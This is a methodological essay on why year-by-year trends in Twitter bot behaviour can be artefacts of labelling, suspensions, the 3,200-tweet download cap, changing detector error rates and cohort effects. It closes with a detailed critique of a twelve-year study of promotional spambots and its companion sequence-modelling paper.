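When researchers plot a bot habit year by year, each point is an average over accounts that somebody labelled, that still existed at the time of the download, and that have visible posts from that year. Let yᵢₜ be the behaviour of account i in year t, such as the share of its posts that contain a link. Let Lᵢ be 1 if someone labelled the account a bot, Eᵢ be 1 if it still existed at the download, and Vᵢₜ be 1 if any of its posts from year t are visible. Each is otherwise 0. The average for year t is

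ȳₜ = Σᵢ LᵢEᵢVᵢₜyᵢₜ / Σᵢ LᵢEᵢVᵢₜ.

A claim that bots changed is a claim about y, but the average of y also changes when L, E or V selects different accounts. L and E are not indexed by year, but they can still produce a trend because the accounts were active in different years. If Twitter had suspended most of the accounts that posted many links in 2012 but few of those that did so in 2018, data downloaded in 2021 would show link posting rising even if bots had not changed. A bias that stayed the same every year would shift the whole line up or down without creating a trend.

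*Drifting*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes similar problems in online data generally. It quotes the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan's advice, "if you want to measure change, don't change the measure", and explains that a platform, its users and their ways of using it all change. During the Gezi protests in Turkey in 2013, for instance, people stopped using the protest hashtags once everyone knew the subject, so hashtag counts fell while the protests continued.

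### A changing mix of accounts

Suppose a corpus contains 300 bots that start posting in 2010 and put links in 20 per cent of their posts every year. Another 700 start in 2014 and put links in 60 per cent. All the bots post equally often. The share of all posts with links is 20 per cent from 2010 to 2013 and 48 per cent from 2014 (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 60), although no bot has changed how often it posts links.

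Such a rise can still be real in the sense that new bots have replaced old ones. The demographer Norman Ryder observed in 1965 that a society can change greatly in this way without any individual changing (recounted in Fosse and Winship, 2019, *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*). But the 700 newer bots may be in the corpus only because a researcher happened to find a campaign that began in 2014. Whether the rise reflects a change in bots in general depends on the coverage premise.

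Demographers have a standard way to separate a change in the mix from a change in behaviour. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) traces it to a 1955 paper by Kitagawa, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) gives a symmetric version. If wₖₜ is the share of accounts that belong to group k in year t, and yₖₜ is that group's average, then

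ȳₜ − ȳ₀ = Σₖ (wₖₜ − wₖ₀)(yₖₜ + yₖ₀)/2 + Σₖ (yₖₜ − yₖ₀)(wₖₜ + wₖ₀)/2.

The first sum is the composition effect, and the second is the change within groups. In the example, the composition effect is (0.3 − 1) × 20 + (0.7 − 0) × 60 = 28 points, which is the entire rise.

That calculation assumes that the newer group's link share would have been 60 per cent in 2010. Real data would not contain this number, because the group did not exist then. Data on a group that appears only in the later years can't show whether bots of its kind had changed. The simplest check is therefore to plot each component corpus and each cohort separately, and to compare two years using only the groups present in both. In this example, that leaves the 300 older bots, whose link share did not change.

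A pooled average can move in the opposite direction to every group in it, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, found a case in 1.17 billion Reddit comments. Average comment length fell by 14 per cent between 2008 and 2014. Yet each yearly cohort that joined from 2008 to 2013 wrote longer comments in 2014 than in its first year, and the 2008 cohort's comments had grown by 16 per cent. The overall average fell because newer users wrote shorter comments and there were far more of them.

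*Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) recommends testing routinely for Simpson's paradox. *Can you Trust the Trend?* (Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman, 2018) presents a method that searches for it automatically by comparing the pooled trend with the trends in subgroups. The method can only try groupings recorded in the data, so it can't split bots by campaign if the corpus doesn't record which campaign each bot belonged to.

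A trend can also appear because some accounts leave the corpus. Barbosa and colleagues divided cohorts of Reddit users by how long their members lasted, and found that those who left early had posted less from the start. As these users left, average activity rose, which made it look as if people became more active the longer they stayed. For bots, the average could instead fall as a cohort ages, even if no bot slows down, if the platform suspends the busiest ones first. To check for this, a researcher can compare accounts that lasted equally long, or follow one fixed set of accounts throughout.

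### The last 3,200 posts

Twitter's limit on downloads from an account's timeline can make steady activity look like growth, because it leaves out older tweets. According to X's documentation page *GET statuses/user_timeline*, the service returns at most an account's 3,200 most recent tweets. Reposts count towards this limit even if the researcher asks to leave them out. If half of a bot's tweets are reposts, a request for its original tweets will return only about 1,600.

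Suppose an account posts 1,000 times a year from 2010 to 2020, and a download at the end of 2020 returns only its latest 3,200 posts. The download will contain 1,000 posts from each of the last three years, 200 from 2017 and none from earlier years. On a graph of these posts, the bot appears to start in 2017 and quickly become very active. A researcher who dates bots by their oldest visible post will also put this one in the 2017 cohort instead of the 2010 cohort.

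The cap also affects percentages, because it removes the early posts of busy accounts but not those of quiet ones. Suppose a corpus has equal numbers of quiet and busy bots, all active from 2010 to 2020. Each quiet bot posts 200 times a year, with links in 30 per cent of its posts, and each busy bot posts 2,000 times a year, with links in 90 per cent.

| Year | Visible posts per quiet bot | Visible posts per busy bot | Average per visible bot | Share of visible posts with links |
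|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year, 2010–2018 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 30% |
| 2019 | 200 | 1,200 | 700 | 81% |
| 2020 | 200 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 85% |

The true figures in every year are 1,100 posts per bot and 85 per cent of posts with links. A researcher who saw only the visible posts would conclude that bots had suddenly started posting more and including links far more often.

The cap also affected *A Longitudinal Dataset of Twitter ISIS Users* (Karimi, Squicciarini and colleagues, 2022), which covers a different kind of account. In December 2021 the team downloaded almost 10 million tweets from 6,173 accounts that had reposted or quoted supporters of the Islamic State. The tweets go back to April 2009, but for accounts with more than 3,200 tweets, most of those collected date from 2021. For 1,338 accounts the team reached a download limit and got no more than about 100 tweets each, so the dataset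 in effect has two caps.

It is unclear how many accounts the main cap affected. The paper states that all but 405 of the other 4,835 accounts had more than 3,200 tweets. At 3,200 each, those 4,430 accounts would have supplied 14.2 million tweets, but the team collected only 9.8 million from the whole group.

The cap is easy to detect because a profile includes a running total of the account's posts. The sample profile in X's documentation lists 3,583 posts, so a download would miss at least the 383 oldest. When the total exceeds the number of posts collected, the researcher should treat the years before the oldest collected post as missing data rather than as years without posts, and should also drop the year of that post because it is incomplete.

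Another remedy is to compare accounts over equally long periods. *Structural invariants in individuals language use* (2021) removes every timeline shorter than a chosen number of years and cuts the rest to that length. This excludes the most frequent posters, and a longer period excludes more of them. *Structural invariants and semantic fingerprints in the "ego network" of words* (2022) uses one year for this reason.

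A single download can capture all of an account's posts over T years only if the account, posting at a steady rate, posts at most 3,200/T times a year. That allows almost nine posts a day over one year, but fewer than one a day over ten. A ten-year study based on complete timelines from a single download can therefore describe only bots that post infrequently.

### Totals and rates

Yearly totals rise whenever more accounts become visible. Suppose that every bot in a corpus posts 500 times a year and that 150 of those posts contain links. If 100 bots are visible in 2012 and 400 in 2016, the number of posts with links rises from 15,000 to 60,000. A straight line through the two points climbs by 11,250 posts a year, even though each bot still makes 150 posts with links a year and 30 per cent of all posts still contain links.

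To check for this, researchers can report the number of visible accounts beside each total and divide the total by it. They can also divide by the number of posts, but that measures something else. If every bot posted twice as much with the same proportion of links, links per bot would double but the share of posts with links would stay the same.

Dividing by accounts doesn't correct for bots that start partway through a year. A bot that starts in October and posts at a steady rate will have about four times as many posts in its second calendar year as in its first. Barbosa's team saw a similar steep rise in each Reddit cohort's first calendar year, and the rise was smoother when they counted time from each user's first post. Posts per month of activity would be a fairer measure than posts per calendar year.

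### A detector whose errors change

Studies that use a detector to count bots have a further source of false trends. A detector's sensitivity is the share of bots it flags, and its specificity is the share of humans it correctly leaves unflagged. The share of accounts it flags is

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Suppose that 10 per cent of accounts are bots and a detector has a specificity of 95 per cent. With a sensitivity of 90 per cent, it flags 13.5 per cent of accounts. If its sensitivity falls to 50 per cent, it flags 9.5 per cent. A researcher would report that bots had declined by about 30 per cent, although their share of accounts had not changed. Sensitivity might fall because bots had learned to evade the detector or because its developers had retrained it.

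When bots are rare, changes in specificity matter more than changes in sensitivity. In this example, each point of sensitivity moves the observed share by 0.1 points and each point of specificity moves it by 0.9, because there are nine times as many humans as bots. If ordinary users took up a habit that made the detector more likely to label them as bots, specificity would fall and the measured share of bots would rise. Keller and Klinger reported a rise of 2.8 points among German party followers. If nearly all those followers were people, a fall of about three points in specificity would be enough to produce it.

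If both error rates stay constant, the detector can't create a trend, but it will understate a real one. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that the observed difference between two groups is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For the detector with 90 per cent sensitivity, a real rise of 10 points would appear as 8.5 points.

Botometer did much worse than that at Keller and Klinger's cut-off. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's results across all their accounts imply a sensitivity of about 20 per cent and a specificity of about 98 per cent, so a real rise of 10 percentage points in the share of bots would appear as a rise of less than two points. With German politicians as the human accounts, it would appear as a rise of about 0.4 points.

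Researchers can turn the formula round to estimate the true share. *Catching One in Five* (2026) gives this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

estimated true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the right error rates, the correction gives 10 per cent in both years of the example. If the researcher still uses the old sensitivity of 90 per cent in the second year, that year's estimate falls to 5.3 per cent, and the corrected figures show a larger false decline than the raw ones.

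The correction therefore requires accurate estimates of the detector's error rates in each period. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that rates from a conveniently available test set can be wrong for the material under study, and recommends checking a sample drawn in the same way as the main data. Old labelled corpora are often test sets of this convenient kind. Even with suitable samples, the correction may be unreliable for a weak detector, because it then divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies every small error in the rates.

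Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, show that results can depend heavily on what a researcher assumes has stayed the same. One method assumes that accounts with a given score always have the same probability of being bots. Another assumes that the distribution of scores stays the same among bots and among humans. The Rogan–Gladen correction relies on a simple version of this second assumption when it reuses old error rates.

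They tested both methods on simulated data with a weak classifier. In one simulation, the true share of the class of interest rose from 20 to 60 per cent, but the method with the wrong assumption estimated only 24 per cent for the later period. In another, the true share rose only from 31 to 33 per cent, but the same method estimated 98 per cent. Its errors were much smaller with a strong classifier. It then estimated 53 per cent when the true share was 60, and 63 per cent when the true share was just under 60.

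A researcher can't reliably tell from the scores alone which assumption is right. They have to repeat the hand check of random flagged and unflagged accounts in each period, using the same labelling rules and one fixed version of the detector. The annotators' error rates must also stay constant.

### Age, period and cohort

A bot's behaviour may depend on its age, on the calendar year (the "period") and on the year it started (its "cohort"). An age effect might arise because operators build up an audience before they advertise, a period effect because the platform changes, and a cohort effect because operators design newer bots differently. Even with perfect labels and complete records, researchers can't fully separate these effects from the data alone. Calendar year equals starting year plus age, so one of the three can't change while the other two stay constant.

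The next table gives the percentage of posts with links in a hypothetical corpus.

| Calendar year | Bots started in 2010 | Bots started in 2012 | Bots started in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 28 | 24 | 20 |
| 2016 | 32 | 28 | 24 |
| 2018 | 36 | 32 | 28 |

One explanation is that operators still build the same bots as in 2010, and every bot's link use starts at 20 per cent and rises two points with each year of its life. Another is that changes on the platform raise every bot's link use by two points a year, while operators design each year's new bots with link use two points lower than the previous year's. Both explanations fit every number in the table, but only the second implies that bot design has changed.

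Let α, π and γ be the yearly changes due to age, period and cohort. Fosse and Winship show that α + ν, π − ν and γ + ν fit the data equally well for any number ν. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* points out that this remains true even if researchers observe the whole population. Following the same accounts for years doesn't separate the effects either, because the trend within one cohort is α + π, which combines ageing with changes on the platform.

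Only the straight-line part of each effect is impossible to separate from the others. If link use jumped in 2016 among bots of every age, the jump would stand out from the trend, and a researcher could look for a change in Twitter's rules that year. With a gradual rise over a decade, the researcher would have no particular year to check.

Both papers favour setting bounds over seeking a single answer. In the table, link use within each cohort rises by two points a year, so α + π = 2. Bots of the same age have the same link use whenever they started, so π + γ = 0. Suppose that link use among people on the platform rose by between zero and one point a year, and that changes in the platform affected bots and people equally. Then the period effect π is between 0 and 1, the age effect α is between 1 and 2, and the cohort effect γ is between −1 and 0. On these assumptions, newer bots were built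 to post as many links as older ones or fewer, even though link use rose within every cohort.

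## A twelve-year study of promotional bots, tested

*Bots Don't Sit Still*, the study in which nine of ten features increased, gives enough figures for readers to check each of the four premises. Beale wrote it from his co-author Alzahrani's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Predicting the Behavioural Evolution of Promotional Spambots on Social Media* (2025), and refers readers to the thesis for details of how the data were collected and labelled. The posted version is still a draft, with "tbc" where the conclusion should be, so some of the oddities in its numbers may be drafting errors.

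### What the study found

Alzahrani and colleagues downloaded the tweets of their 2,615 bots with Twint, a program that reads Twitter's website. They report collecting up to 3,200 of each account's most recent tweets, for a total of 2,798,672.

For each year from 2009 to 2020, the team counted original tweets, reposts, replies, and posts with links, hashtags, emojis, or pictures and videos. They also counted posts that repeated the account's own text, posts of each sentiment, and the languages each account used. They added up each count across all the bots and fitted a straight line to the twelve yearly totals. Posts with links rose fastest, by 22,413 a year. Only the language count fell, by 41 a year.

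They then grouped the bots by the year of their first tweet in the data. The first generation (2009–2012) posted least and rarely replied. The second (2013–2016) posted most, with links in 56.8 per cent of its posts. The third (2017–2020) posted more than the first but less than the second, and used more pictures and a wider range of emojis. The average number of languages per account rose from 3.91 to 4.41, then fell to 3.08, which doesn't fit the paper's remark that newer bots are often more multilingual.

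A third comparison grouped bots by lifespan, the time between an account's first and last tweets in the data. Bots that lasted one to four years posted most intensely and repeated themselves most. Those that lasted nine to twelve years posted less and used more languages.

The second half of the paper is about combinations of features. The team turned seven aspects of a post into 18 yes/no features, such as "has a link" and "has no hashtag", and compared all 153 possible pairs. In almost every pair, the two features were statistically dependent. The number of pairs with a moderate or strong correlation rose from 52 in the first generation to 92 in the second and 128 in the third. The team interprets this as bot developers learning to combine features more deliberately.

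The team acknowledges several limits. The study covers only bots that other researchers had already caught, and undetected bots may behave differently. The cap on tweets may leave out the early behaviour of old accounts. Yearly totals and straight trend lines can hide short campaigns and sudden changes. Twitter also changed, and the team calls separating the effects of those changes from the bots' own adaptation "an open challenge".

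### Rising totals, falling shares

Yearly shares would be safer than totals, but the paper does not give them. Its slopes allow a rough check. Slopes fitted to the same years can be added, so those for original tweets (17,084), reposts (3,698) and replies (3,866) imply that total posts grew by 24,648 a year. On the fitted lines, a feature's share of posts rises only if its share of this growth is larger than its overall share of posts. The third and fifth columns of the table are calculated from the paper's figures.

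| Feature | Growth in posts a year | Part of the growth in all posts | Reported share of posts | Implied change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 22,413 | 91% | 57% to just over 79%, by group | Rise |
| Pictures or videos | 17,889 | 73% | About 11% | Rise, but the figures conflict |
| Hashtags | 14,712 | 60% | Under half | Rise |
| Repeated text | 8,790 | 36% | Over half | Fall |

The paper lists repeated text as one of nine features that increased, but the share of posts containing it apparently fell. That fall fits the team's own observation that later generations of bots wrote slightly more unique text. Someone building a detector would expect newer bots to repeat more text if they relied on the list, and less if they relied on the observation.

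The paper's figures for pictures and videos can't both be right as they stand. If 11 per cent of the 2.8 million tweets had a picture or video, there were about 308,000 such tweets. A line fitted to twelve yearly totals is steepest when all the tweets date from the last year, and its slope is then the overall total divided by 26. The slope therefore could not exceed about 11,800 a year, but the paper reports 17,889. The 11 per cent may be an average over accounts instead of tweets, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

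The paper also reports up to 206 hashtags in one third-generation post, as a sign of aggressive promotion. A single ordinary tweet could not hold that many, because even one-letter hashtags would need 412 characters and the limit was 280.

Links and hashtags pass this check, so their shares of the visible posts probably did rise. The rise could still be because the posts came from different accounts.

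### Two tests on twelve points

The team's formal evidence comes from two tests of whether a series is stationary, which roughly means that its average and variability stay the same over time. A series can be non-stationary because it follows a steady trend, with fluctuations around the trend that die away. It can also have a unit root, which means that the effects of a shock never die away, as in a random walk.

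The Augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test starts from the assumption that there is a unit root. A common version fits the equation

Δyₜ = a + bt + ρyₜ₋₁ + c₁Δyₜ₋₁ + c₂Δyₜ₋₂ + error,

where yₜ is the total in year t and Δyₜ is the change since the year before. If ρ is zero, nothing pulls the series back towards its trend. If ρ is clearly negative, the series does return, and the test rejects the unit root.

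The Kwiatkowski–Phillips–Schmidt–Shin (KPSS) test starts from the opposite assumption, that the series is stationary, either around a fixed level or around a trend. It takes the gaps eₜ between the data and that level or trend, and adds them up as they go along: Sₜ = e₁ + … + eₜ. The test statistic for n years is

Σₜ Sₜ² / (n²s²),

where s² measures how variable the gaps are, allowing for links between neighbouring years. In a series that wanders, gaps with the same sign come in long runs. The sums then grow large, and the test rejects stationarity.

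In the team's data, the ADF test did not reject a unit root for any of the ten features. The lowest p-value was 0.368, for reposts. (The statistic printed for original tweets, 1.63, is probably missing a minus sign, because its p-value fits −1.63.) The team concluded that none of the series could be treated as stationary, but failing to reject a unit root doesn't show that there is one. The twelve years of data leave only nine usable years for estimating the five coefficients in the equation above. A test with so little data would often miss stationarity.

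At the usual 5 per cent level, the KPSS test rejected stationarity around a fixed level only for reposts (p = 0.036) and emojis (p = 0.049). For the other eight features, including links, hashtags and repeated text, neither test rejected its starting assumption, so the data are compatible with a fixed level, a trend or a random walk. The team classed all eight as following a "deterministic" trend because the KPSS test did not reject stationarity around a trend, but it did not reject stationarity around a fixed level either.

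The totals may still have risen. A slope of 22,413 a year adds up to about 247,000 more posts with links in 2020 than in 2009, and a rise that large may be obvious on a graph. But the paper gives no margins of error for its slopes, so the formal evidence for most of the trends is much weaker than its ten uniform verdicts suggest. Even if the totals did rise, neither test can show whether the bots posted more or the download included more of their recent posts.

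### Where the tweets came from

The ten sources contribute very unequally. The shares and the averages per account in the next table are calculated from the team's counts and the sizes of the source corpora. The last column gives the date by which the original researchers had collected the accounts.

| Source | Accounts used | Share of the source's bots | Share of all tweets | Tweets per account | Earliest tweet | Collected by |
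|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao Yang's spammers | 565 | 57% | 13% | 620 | 2007 | About 2011 |
| Job advertisers, first group | 104 | 24% | 8% | 2,121 | 2009 | January 2017 |
| Job advertisers, second group | 227 | 20% | 3% | 423 | 2013 | January 2017 |
| Talnts promoters | 694 | 20% | 4% | 151 | 2014 | January 2017 |
| Amazon advertisers | 151 | 33% | 39% | 7,184 | 2012 | January 2017 |
| Bought followers | 560 | 17% | 6% | 279 | 2012 | April 2013 |
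| Caverlee-2011 | 205 | 0.9% | 19% | 2,611 | 2006 | August 2010 |
| Gilani-2017 | 33 | 2% | 3% | 2,731 | 2016 | April 2016 |
| Varol-2017 | 37 | 4% | 3% | 2,375 | 2008 | Early 2016 |
| Stock-2018 | 39 | 0.5% | 3% | 1,867 | 2016 | 2017 |

The study uses 205 of the 22,223 accounts in caverlee-2011, or about 0.9%. The share would be somewhat higher if the team started from the Bot Repository's copy, which Hays and colleagues found to be smaller than the original. These 205 accounts supply almost a fifth of the study's tweets. The paper does not separate the accounts that had vanished from those the team left out because they weren't promotional.

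Twitter's suspensions also affected which bots could be studied. When Cresci and colleagues checked some of their groups for the 2017 paper, Twitter had suspended 99 of the 100 accounts that posted scam links and 73 per cent of the bought followers. It had suspended only 4 per cent of the Talnts promoters and none of the Amazon advertisers. The later study doesn't include the scam group, and its largest source of tweets is the Amazon advertisers. A history based on these data therefore gives most weight to bots that Twitter was slow to remove.

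Those 151 Amazon accounts could produce much of the upward trend by themselves. Their earliest tweet dates from 2012, so they add nothing to the totals for 2009 to 2011 and a great deal to later years. If their tweets were spread evenly from 2012 to 2021, at about 108,000 a year, the group's appearance in the data would add 10,240 a year to the slope for all posts, or 42 per cent of the rise, even though its activity stayed constant from 2012. Because Cresci's team found the group through links to products, its appearance would also raise the share of posts with links.

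The hashtags have a similar problem. The most frequent ones in every generation included "job", "hiring" and "career", and the team describes employment as a shared theme. But 331 of the accounts come from the two groups of job advertisers in cresci-2017, so these hashtags are to be expected.

Not all the accounts are clearly promotional bots, either. Customers bought the 560 followers to raise a follower count, and an account can do that without promoting anything in its posts. The labels of 1,330 accounts, or 51 per cent, rest on a purchase, malicious links or an approach to a decoy, none of which proves that software ran the account. Many of the labels are also old. Lee had caught the caverlee-2011 accounts by August 2010, but their tweets in this study continue until 2021. An account that stayed on Twitter for a decade after being caught is more likely than most to belong to a mislabelled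 person, or to have changed hands.

### Generations based on the first visible tweet

The paper says that its three generations of bots correspond to "distinct deployment periods and design iterations". But the team assigned each account to a generation by the date of its first tweet in the data, and many accounts had probably started tweeting much earlier.

The collection dates show that nearly every account in the third generation is older than its label implies. Only stock-2018 contains accounts that researchers were still collecting after January 2017, and it supplies 39 of the 2,615. The other 2,576 were already on Twitter by then, though a few may have been created in the first days of 2017. For each older account, either its earlier tweets were missing from the download or it had not posted anything before 2017.

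The paper does not report how many accounts each generation has. It calls the generations "equally sized", which probably refers to their four-year periods. If it refers to accounts, each generation has about 870, and at least 830 of those in the third are older accounts.

The same problem affects the boundary between the first two generations. The accounts in the second group of job advertisers had joined Twitter in 2009 on average, but the 227 that the study uses have no tweets from before 2013, so none of them can be in the first generation. The 33 accounts from gilani-2017 were all active in April 2016, when the students judged them, but none has a tweet from before 2016. It's very unlikely that all 33 had started posting in the previous four months. They average 2,731 tweets each, close to the cap of 3,200, which probably removed their earlier tweets.

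For an account that really was dormant, the date of its first tweet may be a better starting point than the date it joined. But the data don't distinguish dormant accounts from those whose early tweets are missing, and only the dormant ones could provide evidence about a new design.

The generations also draw on different sources. At least 993 accounts, including all the Talnts promoters, cannot be in the first generation because their source has no tweets before 2013. The first generation must come from the other six sources, which include the bought followers and Chao Yang's spammers. Bought followers post little, which may be why the first generation seems quiet. The paper does not break its generations down by source, so a reader can't tell how much they differ within any one source.

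The team suggests that the cap may weaken the trends in the early years. But it more likely makes the rise in yearly totals steeper.

With the cap of 3,200 tweets per account, the 151 Amazon advertisers could supply at most 483,200 tweets, but the paper lists 1,084,711 for them. The extra 601,511 tweets are more than a fifth of the whole dataset. Perhaps the cap did not apply to every account, the team combined its download with older files, or some tweets appear twice. Until the discrepancy is explained, it is not safe to compare how much different groups posted, because they may have had different limits.

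Every account with a visible post adds at least one language to that year's language count, and this count fell slightly over the period. The number of visible accounts therefore probably did not grow greatly. The rise in posts more probably comes from more posts per visible account in later years. Real growth in activity would have this effect, and so would a cap that keeps only recent posts.

### Lifespan and generation overlap

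The comparison by lifespan isn't independent of the comparison by generation. The analysis ends in 2020, so an account first seen in 2017 or later can have a lifespan of at most four calendar years and must count as short-lived. An account with a lifespan of nine years or more must have first tweeted in 2012 or earlier, so every long-lived bot belongs to the first generation.

Differences in account lifespan may explain the fall in languages. Long-lived bots used the most languages and short-lived ones the fewest, perhaps because an account has more chances to use another language over ten years than over two. The third generation consists entirely of short-lived accounts, so its lower average of 3.08 languages could come from a shorter period of observation rather than from operators choosing to target fewer markets.

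The cap also tends to make busy accounts look short-lived, because it hides their early years. A bot that posts at a steady rate can show nine full years of activity only if it posts fewer than about 356 times a year. The team found that short-lived bots post more intensely than long-lived ones, and suggested that posting moderately may help bots avoid detection. But the cap would produce this pattern even if posting rates had no effect on survival.

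### No comparison with people

The study contains no human accounts, so it can't separate changes in bots from changes across Twitter. The team writes that videos were effectively absent in the first generation of bots and appeared in the second, and links this to new features on the platform. Newer emoji faces appeared only in the third generation, but no account could have used them before they were introduced. People probably adopted videos and the new emoji too.

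Cresci-2017 also includes 3,474 human accounts that could have served as a comparison group, and 96.5 per cent of them were still on Twitter when Cresci's team checked. These people used Twitter in the same years as the bots, although they aren't typical users, because they had all posted about an earthquake. If their use of pictures rose as fast as the bots', there would be little reason to explain the bots' pictures as an attempt to look human.

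### Correlations between features

The finding that almost all pairs of features are dependent is less informative than it sounds, because some pairs had to be dependent: their definitions exclude each other. A post with a link can't also be a post without one, and a post with positive sentiment can't be neutral. By this count, 15 of the 153 pairs are dependent by definition.

Many of the other correlations duplicate each other with the sign reversed. If posts with links tend to have pictures, posts without links must tend not to have them, so having a link and having no link correlate with having a picture equally strongly but with opposite signs. Removing the 15 built-in pairs and one correlation from each duplicate pair leaves at most 93 different correlations.

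With 2.8 million posts, the team's chi-squared test also detects extremely weak relationships. Even after a correction for 153 tests, two features would count as dependent at a correlation of about 0.002. The test assumes that the posts are independent observations, which they aren't when a bot sends the same template thousands of times.

The growth in moderate and strong correlations is more interesting, because sample size doesn't determine how strong a correlation is. But mixing different bots can create a correlation that no individual bot has. Suppose one group of bots includes hashtags in 90 per cent of its posts and, independently, pictures in 90 per cent. A second group includes each in 10 per cent of its posts, also independently. Within each group, the correlation between hashtags and pictures is zero. In an equal mixture of the two groups' posts, it is 0.64, close to the team's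 threshold of 0.7 for a "strong" correlation.

The later generations could therefore have stronger correlations because they mix campaigns that differ more from one another. The paper's description of the changes is also incomplete, since its summary of how the pairs changed across all three generations marks 67 of them as "not studied". Of the rest, 29 stayed in the same category, 15 increased twice, 19 decreased twice, and 23 moved one way and then back.

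### Families and mutations

*Characterising Behavioural Families and Dynamics of Promotional Twitter Bots via Sequence-Based Modelling* (Alzahrani, Beale and Hendley, 2025), a companion paper, starts from the same accounts and uses methods from genetics. The team converted each post into a seven-letter code. For example, TUMKZDL is an original tweet with a link, no picture or video, no emoji, no hashtag, repeated text and a neutral tone. They then counted how often each bot used each code and grouped bots with similar counts.

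This gave four families: 129 "Unique Tweeters", 101 "Duplicators with URLs", 64 "Content Multipliers" and 94 "Informed Contributors". They total 388 bots, or 15 per cent of the 2,615. The paper does not account for the other 2,227.

The paper has better evidence of change than the yearly totals. The team divided each bot's visible posts into a first, middle and last third, then compared how often a family's most common codes appeared in each third. Every bot contributes about equally to all three, so a changing mix of accounts can't explain a trend. Repeated posts without links became less common among the Unique Tweeters. Repeated posts with links became steadily more common among the Duplicators, but declined and then levelled off among the Content Multipliers.

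These bots seem to have changed what they posted, though not all in the same direction. The comparison can't separate the bots' own development from changes on Twitter, and one bot's middle third may date from 2012 and another's from 2019. The searches that found the bots may also have favoured accounts that had just begun to advertise.

The evidence on "mutations" is harder to interpret as change over time. The team lined up the sequences of different bots, compared them position by position, and called each difference an insertion, a deletion or a substitution. But a difference between two bots does not show that either had changed. Deletions made up 54 per cent of the mutations on average. Some may come from the method, which pads shorter sequences with gaps and counts certain gaps as deleted behaviour, though the team limited this by first grouping sequences of similar length.

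The thesis highlights the finding that closely related bots share mutations. Alzahrani and colleagues looked for changes within each bot's own sequence and then compared bots. Shared mutations were predictable with an F1 score of 0.97 among the ten most similar Content Multipliers, against 0.41 among the ten least similar. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1. However, the team had measured similarity from the same codes in which they then looked for shared mutations, and bots that use the same codes will tend to share changes involving those codes.

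The analysis also does not show that a habit spread from one bot to another. The team counted a transfer if the second bot made the same change at the same or a later position in its sequence of posts, regardless of date. A change at one bot's 50th visible post in 2019 would count as earlier than the same change at another's 60th in 2012. Two bots running the same program would also share habits without either copying the other.

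The paper's seasonal example does use real dates. Bots' use of Christmas emojis peaked on 25 December and their use of Halloween emojis on 31 October. Among the Content Multipliers, 13 bots used Christmas emojis, some starting several days before others. The team considers this order consistent with a change spreading through the family, but people who decide independently when to start using Christmas emojis also start on different days.

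### What a reanalysis could settle

The study's practical advice to detector builders mostly holds. The visible posts of these accounts differ from year to year, and a detector trained on one part of the data may do badly on another, whether the bots changed or the mix of accounts did. The shares of links and hashtags in the visible posts also seem to have risen, and the comparison of thirds suggests that some individual bots changed. But these results don't establish the broader claim that promotional bots as a class adapted to become more expressive and better coordinated.

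The team could remove much of the uncertainty with data it already has or could obtain. It could first publish the number of visible accounts and posts for each source in each year, then recalculate the slopes without the Amazon advertisers. If the rise in link use disappears, it came mainly from that one group of 151 accounts. If the rise appears within most of the other nine sources, a changing mix of sources becomes a much less likely explanation.

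The team needs actual joining dates to define the generations. It could use each account's running total of posts to identify incomplete histories, follow only the accounts with complete records, and report links per month of activity and as a share of posts. This would leave out most of the busy bots, but the change it measured would at least have happened within known accounts.

The stored files of cresci-2017 contain an average of 13,383 tweets per account for the first group of job advertisers, while the later study has an average of 2,121 for each of the 104 accounts it used. Calculating the trend for those 104 accounts from both sets of tweets, up to the end of 2016, would show how much the posts missing from the later download distorted it. The cresci-2017 files could also be used to compare the bots with the 3,474 human accounts over the same years.

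The team could calculate the correlation between each pair of features within each bot, then average the results across bots. If hashtags and pictures became more closely correlated within individual bots, mixing different campaigns could not explain the increase.

According to the companion paper, the bots' coded sequences and the programs used to analyse them will be released. The sequences preserve the order of the posts, but the codes contain no dates, so outsiders would also need the date of each post and the source of each account to run most of these checks.

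## Other evidence that bots changed, and better designs

Researchers have also looked for change in bots by comparing corpora from different dates, following the same accounts from one election to the next, reconstructing the full histories of known bots, and studying accounts that platforms removed. None of these designs establishes all four premises.

| Design | Are the labels valid? | Do the accounts stand for other bots? | Is the record complete? | Does the change belong to the bots? |
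|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpora of different dates | Varies by corpus | Rarely | Yes, with the original files | Not if collection or labelling changed too |
| Same accounts at two dates | Depends on the detector or annotators | Only for accounts that lasted | Yes, if someone saved the posts both times | Partly, if the study follows humans as well |
| Full histories of known bots | Good for openly automated accounts | Only for bots that users noticed | Nearly | Partly, if dated events help |
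| Platform archives | Good for who ran the accounts, poor for automation | Only for what the platform caught and released | Mostly | Not without humans to compare |

### "Newer" bots that were not newer

Cresci's history of successive waves rests largely on the 2017 comparison of "social" spambots, such as the Rome reposters, with "traditional" spambots and fake followers. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* cites the comparison for the claim that platforms remove only 5 per cent of newer bots but 60 per cent of older ones. The next table lists the groups in the comparison by the average year their accounts joined Twitter.

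| Group | Category | Average year of joining | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao Yang's spammers | Traditional | 2009 | 9% |
| Amazon advertisers | Social | 2011 | 0% |
| Fake followers | Fake followers | 2012 | 73% |
| Rome reposters | Social | 2012 | 5% |
| Posters of scam links | Traditional | 2014 | 99% |
| Talnts promoters | Social | 2014 | 4% |

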